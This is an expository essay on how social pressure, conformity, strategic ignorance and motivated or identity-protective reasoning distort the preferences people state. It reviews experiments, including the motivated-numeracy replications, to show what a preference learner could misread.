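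The table shows participants' ratings of how acceptable it is to harm someone for a greater benefit, from 1 (not acceptable) to 7 (acceptable). The last column is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

| Setting | Participants | Warmth prized | Competence prized | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rom and Conway: study of emotional or logical ability | 120 | 4.06 | 4.74 | 0.46 |
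| Rom and Conway: imagined job interview | 200 | 3.21 | 4.36 | 0.45 |
| Rom and Conway: imagined scholarship interview, public answer | 200 | 4.37 | 5.40 | 0.45 |
| Rom and Conway: imagined scholarship interview, private answer | 200 | 5.28 | 5.16 | −0.05 |
| Jin and Peng: mock job interview, three dilemmas | 71 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 0.64 |
| Jin and Peng: mock job interview, footbridge | 64 | 1.81 | 3.31 | 0.98 |

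An effect of 0.45 standard deviations is moderate. If answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 62% chance that a random person facing the audience that prizes competence will accept more harm than a random person facing the other audience. The chance would be 50% if the audience made no difference. Jin and Peng's effects look larger, but their samples were small, so the true effect in their first mock interview could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations.

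These shifts reversed which value people favoured on average only in the imagined job interview, where the two averages fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Some individuals must have crossed the midpoint in the other studies too, but the averages don't show how many. In these experiments, then, an audience more often changed how strongly people favoured one value than which value the typical person favoured.

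The scholarship study is the most informative because participants reported both what they would tell the interviewers and what they privately thought. The foundation's priorities changed the public answers but not the private ones. This counts against the possibility that reading about warmth made people think more about the victim, since that should have changed both. Participants tended more to hide a willingness to do harm than to exaggerate it. Those facing the foundation that prized warmth gave public answers 0.91 points below their private ones, while those facing the other foundation gave public answers only 0.24 points above.

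But the participants only imagined the interview, and they gave both answers to the same researchers. Asking someone for both a private and a public answer also suggests that the two should differ. Jin and Peng's interviews put people under more real pressure, but didn't measure private answers. Participants' answers did track what they thought the recruiter wanted, but Jin and Peng asked about the recruiter only at the end, when participants might have inferred the recruiter's wishes from their own answers. A better test would give one group a real audience and another group real anonymity.

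Rom and Conway suggest that self-presentation may also explain part of the gap between the switch and footbridge cases, because pushing a man looks more cold-hearted than pressing a button. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap. In the 740-person experiment by Everett and colleagues, 72% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 30% in the footbridge case, even though participants were answering an online survey and had little reason to impress anyone.

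People can also manage the impression they make by choosing which reasons to give, without changing their decision. In the crying-baby study, observers thought the student was warmer when he gave emotional reasons and more competent when he gave logical ones, whatever he had decided. If a preference learner collects written explanations along with choices, some of those explanations may therefore be shaped by how people want to be seen.

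### Going along with the group

In conformity experiments, people learn how others have answered before they answer themselves. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing others do so. Kundu and Cummins adapted his method to moral dilemmas in *Morality and conformity* (2013). *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* records a strong effect in their study, though the study had only 33 participants. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) reports a larger test with 120 people on Zoom. Some answered alone, and others answered in a call with strangers who were secretly following the researchers' instructions. The strangers influenced answers overall and on half of the individual dilemmas.

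The effect of a majority's opinion may depend on which side it takes, too. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) gave participants made-up figures for how earlier participants had answered. People conformed strongly to majorities that rejected the sacrifice but little to majorities that accepted it. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people are reluctant to look like someone who would sacrifice others. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, point out that the experiment didn't record anyone's initial judgment, so it couldn't show that people had strategically changed their answers.

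Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, in *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, measured participants' judgments before and after they saw other people's ratings. In an online task validated with 363 participants, people shifted their ratings towards the group's even though no group members were present. Those inclined to accept the sacrifice shifted more than those inclined to reject it.

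Not all of this conformity is socially driven in the sense used here. *Moral conformity in a digital world* distinguishes conforming to win approval from conforming because the group seems to know better. Someone who sees that most people reject a sacrifice may conclude that they have overlooked a good objection. They would change their answer even if nobody ever learned of it, so their resolution isn't socially driven, although other people influenced it. The online results fit this explanation at least as well as a desire for approval. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to vary what people know about the group separately from whether the group can see their answers.

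### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their image by avoiding information that would make a conflict obvious, as Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) showed in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. In the basic version of their experiment, one participant chose how to pay themselves and an anonymous recipient. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each $5. Of 19 choosers, 14 (74%) gave up a dollar to take the fair option.

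In another version, choosers still knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but they couldn't see the recipient's payments. These were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 choosers, 14 (44%) didn't click. In the 16 cases where the payments were the same as before, only 6 choosers (38%) took the fair option.

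If people cared only about the final payments, most of those who had been willing to give up a dollar for fairness would have clicked. Many seem to have cared more about not being knowingly unfair than about getting a fair result. Similarly, if the writer of the reference letter never asks what the new job involves, they can send a warm letter without quite knowing that it will mislead the employer.

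The original samples were tiny, but the main finding has since been well replicated. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Being able to remain ignorant reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points, compared with about 36 points in the original experiment, which probably overstated the effect.

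Why people avoid the information is less certain. Some may be inattentive or not want to spend time on it. Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to see the information were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who received it automatically. That fits the idea that some people used ignorance as an excuse, because the information would have made them feel obliged to share. But the difference could also arise if less generous people were less curious about the recipient.

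### When public and private preferences come apart

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studies what happens when people across a society misrepresent what they want because they feel social pressure. He calls this preference falsification. It goes further than keeping quiet, because the person expresses a preference they don't hold. People may also answer survey questions about political facts to show allegiance rather than report what they believe.

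According to Kuran, a person deciding what to say in public weighs the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. When millions of people decide an issue together, one person's statement barely affects the outcome, so a person will falsify their preference whenever the harm to their reputation outweighs the satisfaction of honesty, even if they care deeply about the issue. But a single reference letter may decide whether the friend gets the job, so the writer has more reason to act on their own view of the right outcome.

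Falsification also reinforces itself, because each person's public statement adds to the pressure on everyone else. Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991), written after communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, illustrates this with an example. Ten people privately dislike a government to varying degrees, and each will oppose it openly once a certain share of the group does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, which brings open opposition to 10%. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so no one joins.

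Now suppose a bad experience lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%. That person joins the first, which brings opposition to 20% and triggers the third. The third triggers the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Only one person's private attitude has changed, yet open opposition has gone from 10% to 90%. An observer who assumed public statements were sincere would have thought the government was popular and then concluded that almost everyone had changed their mind.

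The example shows how public opinion could hide private opinion and then change abruptly, but it can't show how often this happens. Nobody can observe the thresholds directly, and after a revolution it is easy to propose a set that would have produced it. The laboratory experiments give more direct evidence that people misreport their moral judgments, but they involve brief encounters with strangers, and participants don't risk losing a job or going to prison. They are probably a poor guide to how much people falsify their opinions under a repressive government.

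### Is the private answer the real one?

It is reasonable to treat what people say in private as what they really think when they knowingly say the opposite in public because they fear punishment. This is less convincing for the everyday conflicts that a preference learner would usually encounter, though the concept of preference falsification seems to invite it by contrasting a false public preference with a genuine private one.

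Experiments rarely remove every audience. Rom and Conway acknowledge that taking part in any study is a form of communication with the experimenter, so even a "private" answer may be an attempt to make a good impression. People may also give more than one answer in private. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* notes that people tend to choose the sacrifice more readily than they judge it acceptable. For example, someone might say that they would divert the trolley and also that doing so is wrong.

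People also act to preserve their own view of themselves. Pagliaro and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who recalled behaving immorally were then less inclined to cheat, apparently to restore their view of themselves as moral. In the wiggle-room experiment, choosers were anonymous in both versions, yet most were fair when they knew the consequences and most were not when they could avoid knowing. A wish to think well of oneself explains that difference more easily than fear of a bad reputation does.

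People make both the generous and the selfish choice in private, so removing the audience doesn't show which one reflects what they really value. They might sincerely care about fairness but neglect it when ignorance lets them. Or they might want to be selfish and choose generously only when they feel pressured to be fair.

Comparing public and private answers shows how much other people's approval matters, but the private answer isn't necessarily the person's true preference. Someone who writes a warm letter but would have been candid in a confidential one may want to think of themselves as honest just as much as they want to look like a loyal friend.

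## Do people adjust their view of the facts until the conflict disappears?

A writer who wants to be both honest and loyal can avoid weighing the two values by coming to believe that the friend's work was fine. A warm letter is then both honest and loyal. The shop that halved the price of the sturdy table removed a conflict by changing a fact about the world, whereas the writer changes only their own belief.

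A preference learner could easily misread such a letter by assuming that the writer still thinks the work was poor. It would then infer that the writer puts loyalty far above honesty, even though the writer believes they were honest. The change of belief can also hide the influence of an audience. Suppose the writer came to think better of the friend's work because they dreaded the friend's anger. Making the letter confidential would not reveal this influence, because by then they would write the same letter anyway.

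### How people reach the conclusion they want

Motivated reasoning is reasoning guided by the conclusion a person wants to reach, not only by a wish to be accurate. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in 1990, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews that account and the research since. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People often have both. The writer, for example, may want to judge the friend's work fairly and also want it to have been good.

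A directional goal can affect what people remember, what information they look for and how they evaluate what they find. The writer might recall the one project that went well, ask only the colleague who liked the friend, and dismiss a critical appraisal because the manager was new. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, the evidence for selective memory is fairly weak. A meta-analysis found that people remember welcome information better, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies. People also tend to seek out welcome information, though they sometimes study the other side to rebut it.

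The evidence for biased evaluation is clearer. People rate evidence more favourably when they like its conclusion, and researchers offer two explanations, which could both be true at once. People may apply different standards, such as comparing a friend with the worst employee in the office and a rival with the best. Or they may accept welcome evidence quickly and scrutinise unwelcome evidence until they find a flaw.

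Kunda also argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they want to see themselves as objective and so need a justification that looks reasonable. Such a justification is easier to construct when the evidence is ambiguous. If the friend's reports were sometimes late and sometimes excellent, the writer can build a case for them, but that is much harder if the friend lost three clients in a month. Acting on a false belief can also hurt the person who holds it. Someone who wrongly thinks they are a great athlete will find out at their first race. The writer of a reference letter is less likely to face such consequences, because the new employer is the one who finds out whether the friend can do the job.

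### When an act seems wrong, it also seems useless

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, proposed that people often resolve moral conflicts by adjusting their beliefs about an act's consequences to match how right or wrong the act seems in itself. They first tested this with the footbridge dilemma. Compared with participants who found pushing the man acceptable, those who thought it inherently immoral also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more. Someone who believes that pushing the man is wrong and probably wouldn't work hardly faces a dilemma. Some participants evidently don't accept the stated consequences, although researchers who use the footbridge case to study how people weigh lives against a prohibition usually assume they do.

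Liu and Ditto found the same pattern in political questions. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, they surveyed 1,567 visitors to a website run by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for one of their studies. The questions covered capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. Participants rated how wrong each policy was regardless of its effects, for example whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They then estimated the policy's costs and benefits. On all four issues, the more strongly participants judged a policy immoral, the fewer benefits and the greater costs they expected from it. A later chapter by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, reports similar results for other issues, including vegetarianism and same-sex marriage.

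These correlations could arise because people reasonably base their moral views on factual beliefs. Someone might oppose the death penalty, for example, because they believe it doesn't deter crime. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, measuring people's views on capital punishment before and after they read an essay. Half the essays argued that it is inherently moral and half that it is inherently immoral, and none mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed both participants' moral views and their factual beliefs. People who had come to see the death penalty as more immoral now thought that it prevented less crime and killed more innocent people.

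The direction of influence matters because any rational model would have factual beliefs shaping values rather than the reverse, as Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) point out in an early version of their study of values and beliefs. The essay experiment is therefore better evidence than the surveys, but it doesn't prove that participants wanted to avoid a conflict. They might have assumed that someone who argues well against executions also knows that executions don't work, or they might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

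The results also complicate Greene's theory, which attributes utilitarian judgments to controlled reasoning. A commentary by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect beliefs about risk, argues that reasoning about consequences is especially open to bias. Such reasoning relies on disputed facts, which a skilled reasoner can bend more easily than a flat rule against killing. The commentary also notes that Liu and Ditto found the link between moral and factual beliefs in both liberals and conservatives, and that it was stronger among conservatives by what they called a modest amount.

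### Evidence that drifts towards the decision

People's views of the evidence can shift even when they have no stake in the outcome. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 54 students to judge a fictional lawsuit. An investor named Smith had posted a gloomy message online about a software company, Quest. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, such as whether the message was well founded and whether it had caused the collapse. They also disagreed about whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

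The students rated the arguments twice, first as separate questions before they heard of the lawsuit, and again after giving a verdict. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a scale from −5 to 5, on which positive numbers favour Quest. The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. The two groups' ratings began close together, at 0.37 for those who chose Quest and −0.20 for those who chose Smith, but ended at 1.42 and −1.56. At first, students mildly agreed with both the newspaper and the telephone comparisons. By the end, those who accepted one tended to reject the other. Although the students split almost evenly on the verdict, three quarters chose one of the two highest levels of confidence.

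Holyoak and Simon explain this with a model in which beliefs and possible decisions support or inhibit one another, and the mind adjusts all of them until they fit together. A slight leaning towards one verdict makes the arguments for it look better, which strengthens the leaning. To check that the students weren't just justifying a verdict they had already reached, the researchers told 30 of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and had them rate the arguments in the meantime. Their ratings already showed most of the shift. But these students had just stated a preliminary leaning, and 24 of the 30 stuck with it, so some may have been justifying that leaning.

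The shift appeared again in a small replication with 19 students who rated the arguments a week before reading the case. When later asked to recall their first ratings, those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. The difference between the two groups' memories fell just short of statistical significance. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports that the shifts persisted in further studies that varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match.

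In a third experiment, Holyoak and Simon tried to start the process themselves. They told 32 students that Smith had a history of honest criticism and another 32 that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. Only 28% of the first group decided for Quest, compared with 78% of the second. The second group was also more inclined to believe that the message was unfounded and had caused the collapse. Holyoak and Simon interpret this as a change in one belief causing changes in the others. But some of those inferences are reasonable, because an honest critic is more likely to be right and a man who has harmed companies before is more likely to have harmed this one. The groups did not differ significantly in their views on free speech or on what the internet resembles, two points on which Smith's character has no logical bearing.

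The writer of the reference letter may therefore come to see the friend's work more favourably without any wish to do so. They might lean towards writing a warm letter for some minor reason, and as they draft it, the late reports might come to seem less serious and the good project more typical. If an assistant later asked how hard the choice had been, they might sincerely remember less conflict than they had felt.

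### Choosing a principle to fit the case

People can also keep their view of the facts and change the principle they apply. The writer might decide that a reference is a kind of advocacy, which employers know to discount, so ordinary standards of honesty don't apply. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested whether people choose principles this way. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. 87% said race shouldn't matter, and the same percentage said nationality shouldn't.

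Another 88 students read a version of the footbridge dilemma in which a man throws someone in front of a trolley to save 100 people. The victim was either Tyrone Payton, sacrificed to save members of the New York Philharmonic, or Chip Ellsworth III, sacrificed to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected students to infer the victim's race from his name. Students rated the act and also general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people. Liberals endorsed the sacrifice more when the victim was Chip, while the more conservative students showed no reliable difference. A second experiment with 176 people used a crowded lifeboat, changed only the victim's name, and gave the same result. When the researchers asked some of these participants whether a victim of another race would have changed their answers, 92% said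 no.

In a third experiment, 144 students judged a military attack that killed civilians as a side effect. Conservatives were more accepting when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans, whereas liberals showed no reliable difference. The conservatives' responses may reflect bias, but the attackers changed along with the victims, so a conservative who thought the American cause was better could have applied the same principle to both cases and reached different answers.

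In one experiment, the same 38 students judged both trolley cases. Their answers to the two cases were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, and every student said that race shouldn't count. Yet liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject the sacrifice in both cases, while those who read about Chip first were more inclined to accept it in both. The students apparently chose a principle to suit the first case and then felt bound by it. An assistant that tested such a user for consistency would find almost none of the variation that Boerstler and colleagues saw in the kidney dilemmas, even though the order of the cases had helped determine the user's principle.

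This evidence is weaker than the variety of experiments suggests. The samples were small, direct replications seem to be lacking, and in four of the five experiments the key result only just reached statistical significance. In one of those four, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing patriotic or multicultural words before they judged the military attack, and that kind of priming has generally replicated poorly.

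### The Bayesian objection

People often want their existing beliefs to be true, so someone who rejects unwelcome evidence may be protecting a belief they want to keep, or may find the evidence implausible given everything else they know. A Bayesian, who revises their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would sometimes reject such evidence too.

Suppose the writer has no wish either way but, after years of working beside the friend, is 90% sure that the friend's work was good. The writer reads a critical appraisal of it. Half of all appraisals are careful, and these reach the right verdict 90% of the time. The other half are careless and are right half the time. A careful appraisal would be critical if the work was good and the appraiser made a mistake, or if the work was bad and the appraiser noticed, so the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that a careless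 appraisal would be critical is 0.5. The probability that the critical appraisal is careful is therefore 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or 26%. If the appraisal had praised the work, the probability would be 0.82/(0.82 + 0.5), or 62%.

The writer trusts a favourable appraisal more than twice as much as a critical one, which looks just like bias. The table shows how three people with different prior beliefs should respond to the critical appraisal.

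| Belief that the work was good, before | Probability that the critical appraisal is careful | Belief that the work was good, after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 62% | 5% |

All three read the same page and reason correctly, yet they disagree about both its quality and the friend. This defence holds only if the writer still revises their belief, which should fall to 41% after three independent critical appraisals of this kind. They must also use their prior belief only once. If they first marked the appraisal down to 26% because of its conclusion, and then used that lower figure to decide how far to revise their original belief, they would end at 85% instead of 79%.

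The defence also takes the prior belief for granted. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that weighing new evidence against old is a sound strategy only if the person acquired the old evidence soundly. If the writer was 90% sure only because they liked the friend, much of that error will remain even if they update correctly. Others hold that people should judge the quality of evidence without regard to its conclusion, and by that standard even the Bayesian writer is at fault. Hutmacher and colleagues consider this a question about what rationality requires, so experiments can show whether people reason like Bayesians but not whether they should.

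### Separating what people want from what they expect

The middle row of the table suggests a way to isolate the effect of desire. A person who thinks both verdicts are equally likely has no reason to trust one more than the other, so any difference in trust must come from something else. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Thaler used this idea. Participants guessed the answers to questions about politicised topics or their own performance. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. If a participant thought higher and lower were equally likely, a Bayesian in their position would trust both messages equally. Participants put too much trust in messages that favoured their political party or flattered their performance.

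Another method is to measure beliefs and desires separately. In a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some without knowing its results. Prior beliefs and desires both contributed to biased judgments. The separation isn't perfect, since someone may say a policy works because they want it to.

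Researchers can also ask about something that prior beliefs shouldn't affect, such as whether a text is clear. *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments in which 7,040 people read research summaries that were identical except for their conclusions. One summary reported either that liberals were more open-minded than conservatives or the reverse. A surprising conclusion might justify doubts about the methods, but it is hard to see how it could make the same sentences harder to understand. Across the experiments, people who were offended by the findings were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible. They also made contradictory complaints, such as that the findings were both preposterous and old news. Results were more mixed in the first study, of 397 people, where offence was only weakly related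 to reported confusion.

Qiao's own experiment controlled both beliefs and desires. Participants saw a coloured ball from one of two urns, X or Y, and estimated the chance that it came from X. The urn stood in one of two carts, and the mix of colours in the urns differed between carts, so the same colour could point to X in one cart and to Y in the other. Participants knew all the probabilities. In some rounds they earned more if the urn was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X without making it more likely. Their estimates for X rose by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

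The average combines people who reasoned in different ways. More than 60% of participants took both carts into account, as a Bayesian would, and their estimates barely moved. About 17% relied only on the cart that best explained the ball, and their estimates rose by 8.4 points. A wish can have a large effect on people who settle on a single explanation, because it may make them switch to another. For example, the friend's missed deadlines might be due to carelessness or to an impossible manager. A writer who considers both explanations is less likely to deceive themselves than one who picks whichever seems to fit. However, a small payment for a coloured ball matters much less than a friendship, and earlier experiments with assigned payoffs had conflicting results on whether people shift their beliefs at all.

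Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that people judge welcome evidence more favorably across many topics and methods, and that both desires and prior beliefs probably contribute. It is usually unclear how much each contributes in a particular case. The difference matters to an assistant helping with the letter, because a writer who simply expected the friend's work to be good should change their mind after seeing enough appraisals, while one who needs it to have been good may find fault with each one. The second writer may also think a friend ought to do this, since *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports that people often treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for belief.

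## Does loyalty to a group distort reasoning?

The writer of the reference letter risks disappointing only one friend, but someone who doubts what their church or political party believes may disappoint hundreds of people. Beliefs about some factual questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, have also come to mark which side a person is on. A gun owner who reads that a handgun ban cut crime may therefore face a conflict between honesty about the evidence and loyalty to other gun owners. Like the letter writer, they can avoid this conflict by misjudging the facts.

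Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group or their sense of belonging to it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed the best-known theory of it and claimed that people who are good with numbers are the most biased. Later experiments have mostly contradicted that claim but have usually found that people interpret evidence in favour of their own side.

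### Why a mistaken belief can be cheap

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, start from how a belief affects the person who holds it. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change or gun control suffers almost no harm from the mistake, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to affect the outcome. But if they contradict their group, they may lose their friends' trust, and perhaps even work.

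Suppose that the better gun policy is worth $1,000 to someone, and that their opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding which policy wins. Being wrong costs them a hundredth of a cent on average. They would pay more than that to avoid a single awkward dinner with their in-laws. Kahan and colleagues conclude that it makes sense for each individual to believe what their group believes, and some philosophers defend this as rational. But if everyone does this, the country's citizens can't agree on evidence about dangers that affect them all.

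Kahan's argument resembles Kuran's account of preference falsification, in which people hide what they think, but Kahan makes the stronger claim that people sincerely come to agree with their group. People can lose more by disagreeing with their group than by being wrong, but that doesn't establish that their agreement is sincere, because they could keep their friends just as well by pretending.

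Kahan and colleagues also think the conditions for identity-protective cognition are rare, because few factual questions become symbols of group membership. Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and people at every level of scientific understanding generally accept the evidence on such questions.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

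Kahan's theory predicts that people who reason well with numbers will disagree the most on politically charged questions, because they are better at finding support for what their group believes. A simpler explanation is that disputes over evidence arise mainly because many people don't understand it. If so, people who reason well with numbers should disagree the least.

Kahan and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,111 American adults in 2013. They measured each participant's political outlook and numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then read about a fictional study of either a new cream for skin rashes or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. This is one version of the results for the gun ban, with the percentages added:

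| | Cities where crime increased | Cities where crime decreased | Share where crime increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on concealed handguns | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| No ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts and had to say whether crime was more likely to increase or to decrease in cities with a ban than in cities without one. The correct answer was that it was more likely to decrease, because crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with a ban. The ban looks harmful at first glance because 223 is much larger than both 75 and 107, but there were more than twice as many cities with a ban. The researchers chose the numbers so that both of these shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. For other participants they swapped the column headings, so the ban looked helpful at first glance, but crime was more likely to increase in cities that had one. The skin-cream problem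 used the same numbers and also came in two versions.

59% of participants got the task wrong. On the skin cream question, more numerate participants did better whatever their politics, and 75% of those in the top tenth for numeracy were right. On the gun ban question, only 57% of the top tenth were right. Numeracy helped liberal Democrats when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, but made little difference when it was that the ban increased crime. Conservative Republicans showed the reverse pattern.

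Kahan and colleagues explain this by proposing that numerate people tend to do the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer they see at first glance. A numerate liberal who glances at the table above sees an unwelcome answer, checks it, and finds a welcome one, while a numerate conservative sees a welcome answer and stops. Less numerate people are more likely to accept their first impression whether or not they like it, so their politics affects their answers less.

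The researchers then used a statistical model to compare people at two levels of numeracy. Among highly numerate participants, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among less numerate participants, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the study's evidence for motivated numeracy, the idea that people use their skill with numbers selectively to defend what they already believe. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly have been between 4 and 36 points. The evidence that politics affected the answers was much firmer than the evidence that numeracy made the effect larger.

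### The replications

Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to replicate motivated numeracy, but a guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list ten replication attempts by independent teams. One, in Australia, reproduced the finding, six failed to, and three had mixed results.

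The failed replications included *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, in which Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 people and found no greater polarisation among the highly numerate. Persson and colleagues ran a larger test, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which Stagnaro and colleagues class as mixed. Persson's team found that people answered more accurately when the result suited their politics, but didn't find good evidence that numeracy strengthened this tendency.

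*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no distortion even from political loyalty. The team showed made-up COVID-19 data to 1,500 Americans just before the 2020 presidential election, when masks and lockdowns were highly divisive. Democrats and Republicans interpreted the data about equally well, whichever party the results favoured.

At least one analysis partly supports Kahan, though. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, reanalysed a 2022 study by Guay and Johnston that used a similar table. The effect of a welcome result grew with numeracy when they defined "welcome" by a participant's ideology or party, but not when they defined it by the participant's position on the issue itself. They were checking whether differences in numeracy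 could have distorted the study's main results, so this was not a planned test of motivated numeracy.

Kahan and his co-authors had suggested that replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues designed an experiment to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 Americans from AmeriSpeak, a panel that uses probability sampling to represent the national population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They also registered their plans in advance.

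Each participant considered one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They stated their position, took a nine-question numeracy test, and interpreted a table containing Kahan's original numbers. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics, with a margin of error of about 4 points. More numerate participants were more accurate, and numeracy helped them almost equally whether the result was welcome or not (estimated benefits of 0.111 and 0.110 on the same scale). There was therefore no sign that more numerate participants were more biased.

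On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the result was in the opposite direction from Kahan's pattern. A welcome result raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by only 2 points among the more numerate half, although the interaction with numeracy was not statistically significant. Taxation came closest to Kahan's pattern, but that result wasn't significant either. With five topics, one or two such departures could easily arise by chance.

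Newer findings are mostly consistent with those of Stagnaro and colleagues. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) reports two studies with 556 and 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read two fictional studies of stricter rules on carbon emissions, one in which emissions fell and one in which they rose. People tended to interpret both in line with their existing attitude to the rules, and numeracy didn't change how strongly they did so. More numerate people were better at noticing that the two fictional studies had opposite results.

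In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) replaced the gun ban with a question that divides Europeans: whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms affects support for extremism. Participants with more and less authoritarian views both tended to answer more accurately when the result suited them, and greater numeracy again did not increase the bias. However, authoritarian views also affected answers about the skin cream, an unpredicted result that is hard to attribute to politics.

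Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, describe a growing consensus that analytic thinking usually improves reasoning on such matters, or at least doesn't worsen bias. In a survey experiment on sorting true news from false, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at making correct judgments that contradicted their own positions. On some topics, though, higher ability strengthened motivated answers, which the researchers suggest happens when a topic is complex. Kahan's result may therefore hold in some circumstances, but not as a general rule about people with high cognitive ability.

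### Loyalty or prior belief?

Most of these experiments found that people interpret data in line with their politics, but that doesn't establish that they do it out of loyalty. Someone may resist a result because they had good reason to expect a different one, as with the critical appraisal of the friend's work.

The COVID-19 experiment also accidentally showed how much expectations matter. One of its tables compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with seasonal flu had a dry cough. Most people concluded that the cough was more common with COVID-19, whether or not the numbers supported this (86%, averaged over the two versions of the table). People don't lose friends over their beliefs about a cough, so they were presumably relying on what they had heard about the disease.

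Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of politics from that of prior beliefs by also measuring what participants already believed about each policy's effects. Participants were 6 points more accurate when a result fitted these beliefs, and still 8 points more accurate when it fitted their politics. Prior beliefs therefore don't seem to explain the whole effect. But if the questions measured beliefs imprecisely, some of their influence could be mistaken for an effect of politics.

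In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave Kahan's problems to 1,000 American adults and got a different result. They found motivated numeracy when they classified participants by their prior attitude to gun control, but not when they classified them by political identity. This suggests that numerate people, if they defend anything, defend their own opinion rather than their party's. However, the data were noisy, as participants answered correctly 49.9% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

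Even if these experiments showed a clear effect of political identity, Kahan's explanation would remain uncertain, because they don't vary the social penalty for disagreeing, which is central to it. Participants answered online, where no fellow Democrat or Republican would think less of them for reading a table correctly. Kahan could reply that people carry habits formed in public into private settings. To test that, researchers would need to vary whether members of a person's group could see the answer, or compare people whose friends all agree with people whose friends don't.

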